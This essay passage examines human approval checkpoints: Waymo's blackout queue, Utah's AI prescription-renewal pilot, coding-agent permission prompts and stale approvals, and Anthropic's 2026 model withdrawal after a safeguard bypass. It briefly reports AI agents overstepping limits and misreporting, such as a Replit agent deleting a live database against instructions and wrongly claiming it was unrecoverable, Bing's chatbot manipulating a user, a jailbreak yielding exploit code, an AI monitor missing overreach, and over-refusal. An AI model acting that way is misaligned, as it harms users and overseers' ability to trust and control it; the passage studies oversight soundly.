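The review also protects the debtor, who has no say in how carefully the claimant's firm works. Garfield offers to create claims in bulk, according to its listing in Xero's online store for accounting software (*Garfield*, 2026). The firm may have to apologise for a mistaken reminder, but a mistaken claim can lead to a default judgment against someone who never opened the letter, as can happen with Germany's automated payment orders. A firm that wants to save solicitors' time should therefore stop checking every reminder well before it stops checking every claim.

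## Driverless taxis in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led many driverless taxis to request human approval at about the same time. Their operator, Waymo, could not answer them all promptly, and stationary cars blocked buses, a fire engine and an ambulance. The disruption was wider than when a solicitor goes home for the evening and holds up one claim. Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and had more than 2,500 cars in service in five parts of the United States, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

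### How a car asks for confirmation

Waymo (2026) described the process in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses driverless taxi services:

1. The car recognises that a traffic signal is dark and treats the intersection as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns.
2. In some cases, such as a blackout, the car's software asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to proceed.
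3. The car waits until a worker responds, which usually happens promptly.

The remote workers advise the software but do not steer the car. Waymo (2026) stated that about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that they work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and that only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped car. Signals typically take a quarter of a second or less to travel between a car and a worker, so a long wait normally means no worker is free.

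Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these confirmations during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution". They had worked in smaller power cuts. But the filing mentions no time limit after which a car would proceed or pull over by itself, whereas the Shanghai hospital set a 30-second limit for pharmacists.

### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

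A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. The timeline below combines Waymo's filing, the city's reply (*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, 2026) and the mayor's text messages to Waymo's chief executive, published in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
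|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own depots are losing power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual level, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stationary Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
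| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of obstructions than at any other time that day |
| 8:24 p.m. | The chief executive texts the mayor that all the reported locations are clear |

Some cars remained on the streets after Waymo suspended the service. A car returning to a depot has to cross any intersections on the way where the traffic lights are out, and may need confirmation at each. Waymo told some cars to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves.

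Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. Waymo pointed out that ordinary congestion or other drivers caused some of these stops. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, somebody had to retrieve the car in the other 63 cases, though some of those cars were parked out of the way of traffic.

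City staff identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved public transport, and one bus or tram was 41 minutes late. SFMTA believes staff missed some incidents because they put emergency work first.

City staff could not easily reach Waymo either. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to its hotline for first responders and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline was supposed to help when a car blocked an emergency crew, but the power cut overloaded both it and the confirmation system. Dispatchers had already had trouble with the hotline during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when they called five times without getting an effective response. The problem continued until the mayor sent a text.

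### Where the accounts differ

Nobody seems to have published an official count of the traffic signals that lost power. Waymo reported that its cars had crossed "more than 7,000 dark signals", and Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) took this as the number of signals without power. San Francisco has only about 1,300 intersections with signals, so Waymo must have counted each crossing, including repeat crossings of the same intersection. eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025) put the number of disabled signals in the hundreds, which is plausible for a power cut that affected a third of the city.

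The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 taxis had stalled, but it appears to have counted stops as taxis. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark traffic signals, the taxis made more than three-quarters of their crossings there without a two-minute wait.

Waymo also reported no notable difficulty at dark traffic signals in the first few hours. The head of the city's emergency department testified that problems began almost immediately, and the car at the substation is evidence for her account. Both accounts may be accurate, since a car can block a fire crew without waiting for confirmation at a signal. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city documented at least four.

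The accounts differ most on the cause. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reported that mobile networks failed and the cars lost contact with Waymo. The filing attributes the delays to too many requests. Both could have happened in different places, but they need different remedies. Extra staff cannot help a car that has no connection, so it would need a way to leave the intersection by itself.

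### Why a gate that works on ordinary days failed

The earlier queue formula applies to a single reviewer. A large team keeps waits much shorter, as long as the requests do not share a cause. The figures in this illustration are invented.

A hypothetical city has 300 driverless taxis and 20 remote workers, who take a minute on average to handle a request. On an ordinary day each taxi sends a request every half hour, so the workers receive 10 a minute. They are busy half the time, and fewer than one request in 200 has to wait.

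Then the power fails, and each car now needs confirmation after every ten minutes of driving. If the workers answered immediately, they would receive about 27 requests a minute, but they can handle only 20. The queue grows until enough cars are stopped that the rest send only 20 requests a minute. By then, a typical car drives for ten minutes, waits for four and spends one under review, so about 100 of the 300 cars are stationary at any moment.

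Fifteen more workers would cut the average wait from four minutes to about a second. Software that needed help at only half as many dark signals would reduce the wait by almost as much. Parking 100 of the cars early would cut demand to about 18 requests a minute, which the original 20 workers could just manage. An operator can therefore relieve the queue by withdrawing part of its fleet, but only if it acts before the cars are stuck.

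Waymo suspended service almost an hour after its cars' requests for help surged. Its incident response manager, Sam Cooper, told city supervisors that it did not immediately cancel trips and suspend service because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. The Voice of San Francisco reported from the hearing that the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic. Both reasons are sensible for a short power cut. The surge began around sunset, but Waymo did not say whether darkness made the cars request help more often.

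The illustration doesn't account for stationary cars blocking one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free the cars in a particular order. If they answer requests in order of arrival, they may tell a car to proceed when the one in front cannot move.

### What Waymo changed and what others asked for

Waymo added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests to remote workers about dark traffic signals, so that it can act sooner. It can also now mark a whole region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more information and reduces the number of requests. But a mistake in marking a region could affect every car there, and fewer human checks may mean more errors at busy, unlit intersections. The filing does not give the share of requests in which a remote worker told a car not to proceed, so it is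 hard to judge how much protection the checks provided.

Waymo also told the supervisors that it had given its hotline staff more training and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to tell them how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many cars it had for each remote worker or when it would increase its capacity. It had earlier withheld the number of stops from the state commission as confidential, then disclosed it three weeks later.

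The commission asked Waymo how many cars had stopped, for how long and why, and how it would prevent a repeat. Waymo replied that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's new rules needed to address. San Francisco disagreed and asked the state to require each operator to:

- write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, and consult local agencies on it;
- give local authorities data on the number, length and location of stops;
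- test the plan in exercises with the city;
- update the plan as the fleet or service area grows.

SFMTA's *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) also raises the problem of new vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. Firefighters can drive a stalled car out of the way if it has these controls, but they would have to wait for a tow truck if it doesn't.

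Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophic failure, Cyprus Mail reports. Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who called the city's hearing, contrasted the hotline wait of about 50 minutes with the 30-second limit he said a new state law sets. That limit would force operators to staff for emergencies, or at least to separate the hotline from routine work, but it would not shorten the queue of cars waiting for confirmation.

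### The traffic jam of 4 July 2026

Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco again after the Independence Day fireworks, in heavy traffic near the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported dozens of stuck cars, while SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reported around a dozen. Some ran out of battery and needed towing. Waymo attributed part of the congestion to unplanned road closures, according to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home*.

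The alert Waymo had added after December counts requests about dark signals, so it probably would not have detected this jam. Waiting also made the problem worse, because a car whose battery ran flat in the jam could not move even when the road cleared.

The mayor then asked California's transportation secretary for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies, as ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports. Later that month, a federal lawmaker proposed national standards to keep the cars from blocking first responders, according to Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026).

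### When pulling over was the wrong response

Critics of Waymo wanted stationary cars to get out of the way, but in October 2023 a car run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, seriously injured a woman by moving out of the way after it had stopped.

On the evening of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car, which braked hard but hit her before stopping. The car's software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after some collisions, so the car moved off towards the kerb, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to about 7 miles an hour.

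Pulling over is a standard safety manoeuvre because a car that stays in its lane may cause another crash or block an ambulance. It is safe only if nobody is under the car or in its path. The software had misjudged what the car had hit. A human driver who felt the impact would probably have got out to look. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise's lawyers hired to investigate, concluded that an attentive driver would have found out what had happened before driving on.

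Cruise recalled 950 cars to update their software so that a car would stay still after a similar crash. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the collision. The state's motor vehicle department also accused Cruise of withholding information about the car's second movement, an accusation Cruise disputed. General Motors later stopped funding the taxi service.

Staying still was the safer choice for the Cruise car until somebody could check underneath it. A remote worker with a clear camera view might have been able to check, but in a citywide emergency that worker could have had many other cars waiting for help.

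### What a bank or hospital can use

A bank could face a similar surge if all its AI agents relied on one service to verify customers' identities and that service failed. Like Waymo, the bank could set an alert for a sudden rise in requests with the same cause, then make one decision for most of those requests and keep its reviewers for large or urgent payments.

If a hospital's laboratory system failed, the software could lack the kidney results it needs to check doses for hundreds of prescriptions. Doctors would then ring the same few pharmacists who were already reviewing the blocked prescriptions. The hospital therefore needs a separate emergency line, with staff who do not also handle the ordinary queue.

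The Cruise collision is relevant to automatic recovery in both settings. If an agent receives no confirmation of a payment, wrongly concludes that the payment failed and sends the money again, it pays the recipient twice. The agent should first check whether the original payment arrived.

A bank can leave a doubtful payment until last and deal with urgent cases first, because a held payment does not physically block the others as a stopped taxi blocks the cars behind it. The closest equivalent in software is an agent that locks a shared record while waiting for approval, which prevents anyone else from updating the record. The agent can usually avoid this by saving its work and releasing the record before asking for approval.

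## AI agents that ask permission in medicine and in software work

Waymo introduced its confirmation requests as an early precaution and still depended on them when the power failed in San Francisco. Utah and a company called Doctronic agreed in advance on the stages by which doctors would stop checking every decision of an AI system that renews prescriptions. People who use AI agents to write software make a similar choice themselves, because the agents ask permission before many actions but usually let users turn the requests off.

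### How the Utah system renews a prescription

Doctronic's system went live in mid-December 2025, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend rules for a company that is testing a new service. The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 for an initial twelve months. A renewal works as follows:

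1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. The system searches Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, a doctor takes over.
4. A chatbot asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests that are due.
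5. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system recommends a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, it passes the case to a doctor.

The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor. The system may not start a new drug or change a dose.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes the list as about 190 common drugs, mostly for long-term conditions. The list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. The last exclusion is not clear-cut, because the memo also proposes that patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list, should have a recent blood test on file.

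Patients whose renewals are delayed may run out of a drug and go without it. The memo cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 US deaths a year, though people miss doses for many reasons that faster renewals would not change. As a fallback, Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's permission.

### From checking every renewal to checking a sample

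The agreement sets out three stages of review. A newer Utah pilot, in which Nolla Health's app prescribes acne creams and gels, follows the same pattern with smaller numbers (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*, 2026).

| What the doctor does | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
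| Reviews each prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Reviews a sample each month | 5–10% | At least 10% |

Accounts of Doctronic's opening stage differ. The agreement and a *JAMA Health Forum* article, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), give 250 patients in total. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, relaying a Politico report, gives 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The drug list has at least nine classes, so that would be at least 2,250 prescriptions.

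If 250 patients each renew one drug from a list of 190, doctors see little more than one patient per drug on average. A few common drugs probably account for most requests, so doctors would see no patients for many of the others. Even if none of the 250 cases had a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 1%.

The agreement names what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no required score. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a reply to the state's medical board, says the system must show "consistent safety" before it moves on. Doctors were still approving every renewal in October 2026, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Either fewer than 250 patients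 had used the service in ten months, or full review had continued beyond that number.

Doctronic has a financial reason to fully automate prescription renewals. It charges $4 for a renewal, which would pay for 96 seconds of a doctor's time at an illustrative rate of $150 an hour. In July 2026 Doctronic expected to make the switch soon, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Garfield.Law's cheapest letters are also priced too low to pay for much professional time.

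### What the first five months showed

In May 2026, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, from Fierce Healthcare, reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor, for reasons that included new laboratory work and complications, according to ACDIS's *News: Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. The doctors considered this caution justified in 69% of those cases and excessive in 31%, according to Origo.

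Applied to 1,000 requests, these percentages give the following picture.

| | Doctor agreed with the AI | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87 |

The doctors judged about three in ten of the system's stops unnecessary, compared with eleven in twelve in the earlier payment example. But they also disagreed with 65 renewals that the system would have issued. If the doctors were right each time, 258 requests called for caution and the system stopped at 193 of them, or 75%.

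Many of those 65 disagreements may have been minor. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that no reported disagreement was rated above "minor-to-moderate" risk and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had left most measurements of them for later stages.

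The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent review, which would be more convincing if its doctors judged each request before seeing the AI's answer. Doctronic had earlier told the state that its AI matched clinicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That figure came from a study of a different task, and the company's founders were among its authors.

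### Liability and the doctors' objections

The agreement stops the state's licensing division from acting against Doctronic for letting an AI authorise renewals, but patients can still sue the company. The division also will not discipline a doctor whose name appears on a renewal if the doctor only relied on the AI and never dealt with the patient. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor.

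However, the company's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 the state's AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Without these changes, a patient harmed by a wrong renewal would have to challenge the validity of the terms in court.

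In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. That reason holds for the opening stage, but the board was concerned that the AI would later authorise renewals without this review. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that members had learned of the pilot from the news. The American College of Physicians (2026) then urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

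Doctors also object that renewing a prescription can reveal a new problem. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News in *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a clinician who hears about a headache or rash considers whether the drug is causing it. Doctronic's chatbot asks about side effects, but it relies on the patient to mention them and on prescription records that leave out blood tests and hospital notes.

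The AI office considered requiring access to the patient's full medical record but recommended only encouraging it, partly because 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and a strict rule could exclude them. It also noted that pharmacists and online doctors often renew drugs without the full record. According to the memo, this comparison has limits, because past records matter most in long-term illness and a pharmacist at least meets the patient.

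The memo also proposed several changes to the drug list and the questions:

- remove flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms;
- before each refill of three drugs that prevent blood clots, ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned operations;
- limit the first supply of those three drugs to 30 days, and require a doctor's visit at about 90 days.

The state kept the pilot but dropped two drugs from the list, HealthDay reports. Its newer pilots also start more cautiously. Nolla met the licensing board before getting approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee its reviews. Another company, August AI, will renew prescriptions for about 148 drugs, starting with lower-risk ones, and outside evaluators will assess it, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. August AI needs the state's written approval before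 it reduces human oversight.

### Rules that deny, allow or ask

A coding agent reads and edits files, runs commands and sometimes changes live systems. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examines 21 agent products, including several for coding. Of these, 15 ask the user to approve individual actions, 16 let the user set boundaries, such as which folders the agent may open, and 14 let the user write rules for the agent.

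*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes how to combine such controls. Software first checks each proposed action against a list of forbidden actions and blocks any match. It then checks the remaining actions against a list of permitted ones and allows any match. A person reviews everything else. The designer sorts actions by how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could reverse it, as in these illustrative examples.

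| Action | Can someone undo it? | Possible harm | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | Nothing to undo | Small | Allow |
| Edit a file that has saved earlier versions | Yes | Small | Allow |
| Email a customer | No | Moderate | Ask |
| Change the live customer database | Sometimes | Large | Ask |
| Delete the only backup | No | Large | Deny |

The forbidden list has to be checked first, because otherwise a general permission to manage files could let the agent delete the backup. Sending unlisted actions to a person is the cautious default, but it produces many permission prompts when the lists are short. Wang, Li and Tian note that one request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts. If there are 40 and the user takes two minutes to notice each, the agent spends 80 minutes waiting.

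Users often respond by choosing "always allow", which widens the agent's permissions, and Wang, Li and Tian found no systematic way in current products to narrow them again. A developer could make such permissions expire when the task ends, or run the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off area where mistakes cannot reach anything important. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in 2025 that a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use. The same reduction would bring the 40 prompts down to about six.

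### What a 93% approval rate can hide

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. It had published figures a month earlier on how behaviour changes with experience. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it hands back to the user.)

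These figures suggest that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. But people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to continue, and they may give it different tasks than new users do. The figures also come from the company that sells the agent.

Wang, Li and Tian call users who face constant prompts "OK-button machines". Such users have approval fatigue, the equivalent of alert fatigue in clinicians. A high approval rate is weak evidence of approval fatigue, because most of what a good agent proposes deserves approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 60 of them harmful, and two users each approve 93%. The careful user refuses 54 harmful requests and 16 harmless ones, while the inattentive user refuses 70 at random and stops about four harmful ones.

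A developer can tell these users apart by comparing approval rates for risky and harmless requests, or by measuring how long people take. Someone who approves a long command in half a second has not read it. Good design can also keep people attentive. In a large 2013 field study by Akhawe and Felt, users continued past about 70% of one type of browser security warning in Chrome and 33% in Firefox. These rates are much lower than the figure of more than 90% that Wang, Li and Tian give for browser security warnings.

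Anthropic has also tried replacing most permission prompts with an AI model that decides which actions to block. In its tests, the model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, if the errors are independent, a 50-step task has an 18% chance of being wrongly stopped at least once. The model also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. An attentive user might do better on a single action, but probably not after dozens of prompts.

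### Approvals that go out of date

A careful approval can still be wrong by the time the agent acts on it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that may approve insurance claims below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. It approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which needs senior approval. If the payment system only checks that an approval exists, it will pay the claim without the senior approval now required.

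Under one proposal, the software records every fact and rule on which an approval depends. If one of them changes, the approval lapses and the software assesses the case again. Changes to unrelated facts leave the approval in force. Immediately before the action, the software checks that the approval is still current, and it prevents any change between the check and the action.

A simpler check of the amount just before payment would also have caught the insurance claim. Recording the reasons helps more when no single limit covers the change. In another example, a senior underwriter agrees to insure a property despite three known problems, and an inspector then reports a fourth. The underwriter had the authority to approve the policy but did so without knowing about the fourth problem.

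Bhadane and colleagues tested the idea on 42 scripted cases. Their system identified 15 approvals that later became invalid, held 14 of the actions in time and reversed one that had already taken effect. The comparison system never rechecked approvals, so it was bound to miss all 15. The researchers acknowledge that the test does not show an advantage over systems that check at the moment of action. Two of the four authors give addresses at runctrl.ai, which appears to be a company that sells this kind of control.

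The risk that an approval is out of date grows with the time between approval and action. If 2% of cases change in a relevant way each day, nearly 10% of approvals are out of date after five days. However, each lapsed approval may put the case back in a reviewer's queue, so an insurer should cancel an approval when the size of the loss changes but not when the customer corrects a telephone number.

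A 90-day prescription has a similar weakness. The patient may develop kidney disease or start another drug in the second week, and the renewal will still supply the old dose. The memo limits the first supply of drugs that prevent clots to 30 days, which shortens this period but requires more frequent renewals.

### Incidents that a checkpoint would miss

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. All 12 occurred both when the user took part in each step and when the agent worked largely alone. The researchers conclude that an approval checkpoint would not have stopped some of the failures.

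Some harmful interactions involve no separate action for the user to approve. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot spent much of a two-hour conversation telling a journalist that it loved him and that he did not love his wife. He could close the window, but an approval prompt before each tool action would have made no difference.

Other incidents harm people who never see the permission prompt. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a 2025 outage in which Amazon's Kiro agent, while fixing a bug, took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The affected customers had never used the agent. Amazon has blamed an employee's access settings rather than AI. Under either explanation, limiting the agent's access would have protected those customers better than another prompt.

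A checkpoint can also miss harm that builds up from steps that are each acceptable. Suppose an agent may refund up to £50 without asking, and a fault makes it issue 2,000 refunds of £50. Each refund is within the limit, but together they cost £100,000. Knight Capital's small orders added up in the same way. Huang and Zhou therefore recommend overall limits on spending and on the number of actions.

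The 695 incidents come from public databases, so they do not show how common each failure is. Wang, Zhu and colleagues checked 280 of the records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in total. The 23 all fit the existing categories.

### Approving each action, a plan or a result

A person can approve each action as it comes, approve a plan before the work starts, or let the agent act and keep the right to reverse the result.

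| | Work for the person | Main weakness | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | One decision per action | Long waits and tired reviewers | Rare actions that nobody can reverse |
| Approve a plan | One longer decision | The situation may change during the work | Long tasks with predictable steps |
| Act, then allow time for reversal | A review afterwards | Nobody may look in time | Frequent actions that are easy to reverse |

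A person who reviews a plan before approving it can see how the steps fit together, which 40 separate prompts would not show. But an agent often learns things during a task that the plan does not cover. The approval should therefore set limits, such as which files the agent may change and how much it may spend, and the agent should ask again before exceeding them.

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards avoids making everyone wait for approval. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors and sees 90% of cases while they can still be reversed. Review afterwards then prevents 72% of the harm, compared with 80% for approval beforehand. Most people would accept that difference for a routine file edit. Review afterwards is poorly suited to instant payments because the recipient may have spent the money before anyone checks.

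The reversal also has to work. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's live database after he had told it to make no changes. He found out only afterwards, and the agent told him that the data could not be restored. He tried anyway and succeeded. A company that relies on reversal should test its backups before it gives an agent access to the live data, and should not rely on the agent to judge whether data can be restored.

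Utah's middle stage also relies on doctors reviewing renewals afterwards. A doctor who finds a mistake can cancel the prescription if the patient hasn't collected it, or call the patient if they have, but can't undo a dose already taken. Later review seems reasonable for cetirizine, an allergy drug on Doctronic's list. Apixaban, which prevents clots, is a harder case because a wrong renewal can cause serious bleeding and a gap in treatment can lead to a stroke. A doctor should approve that renewal first, but the request needs a time limit, after which a pharmacist could consider an emergency supply.

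## What users lose when a system is switched off

An approval gate delays one action at a time, but switching off a system stops everything its users were doing with it. On Friday 12 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic withdrew its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all its customers because the US government had ordered it to keep them from foreign nationals. The models had come out only three days earlier, so few institutions depended on them yet. A faulty software update in July 2024 better shows what hospitals lose when systems they depend on fail overnight.

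### Why an order about foreign nationals stopped everyone

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards against its use in hacking. It gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

The government acted under export-control law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer in California, a customer in Paris and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

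According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A bank can apply new sanctions within a day because it already holds its customers' names and dates of birth, but most software companies have had no reason to ask for a passport. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* points out that a global law firm under a similar order might have to decide by citizenship which lawyers may use a tool.

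The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). NDTV reported that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Axios' source at Anthropic connected the 90 minutes with an earlier call at 1 p.m., in which officials told the company to take the models down and gave no details of the threat.

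A nationality check might not have kept the models running anyway. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official's account of a call that night between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to the official, Amodei had realised that the order meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

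Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, including Opus 4.8, and so did other companies' models.

### The reasons and the objections

The letter did not explain the government's security concern. The trouble had begun when researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify weaknesses in software. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. Amazon told senior officials, and at least five other companies also called them. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, adds that officials reportedly feared unauthorised Chinese access.

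Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) also reports a claim that Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity.

Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor weaknesses that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It later reported that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration code. It argued that no company could release a new model if regulators applied the same standard to everyone. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process with clear rules and technical evidence.

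Anthropic ran the tests itself, but some outsiders agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Other security experts wrote to the government, saying that leading models from other companies had the same weakness.

If they are right, the withdrawal did little to reduce the danger, since an attacker could have used another model. But the government says it ran its own tests, which it has not published, and an official told Axios that no other model was as capable as Mythos. A method that gets something harmless from a very capable model may produce something worse on the next attempt. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether this was a false stop.

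### How access came back

The government controlled the restart and allowed it in stages.

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | Selected partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Selected US organisations |
| From 1 July | The public | Selected organisations, with talks on adding more |

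*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies got Mythos back first. Lutnick's reason was that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for trusted partners, according to GARP (2026), an association of financial risk managers. Fable returned on 1 July on Anthropic's own services. Customers who reached it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to reconnect those platforms.

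Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to argue that it had already dealt with the problem. A US official told Axios that the government's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency (NSA) judged the first changes inadequate, and that the heads of several agencies approved later ones. Anthropic, however, says researchers at the same testing centre agreed that both its old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

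The main addition was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that examines requests and blocks risky ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the method described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so users did not get back quite the same product. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* told lawyers that Fable seemed "even touchier than before".

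Anthropic also agreed to let the government test future models before release. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for how serious a bypass is. The draft scores a bypass on four points:

- how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily someone could find it.

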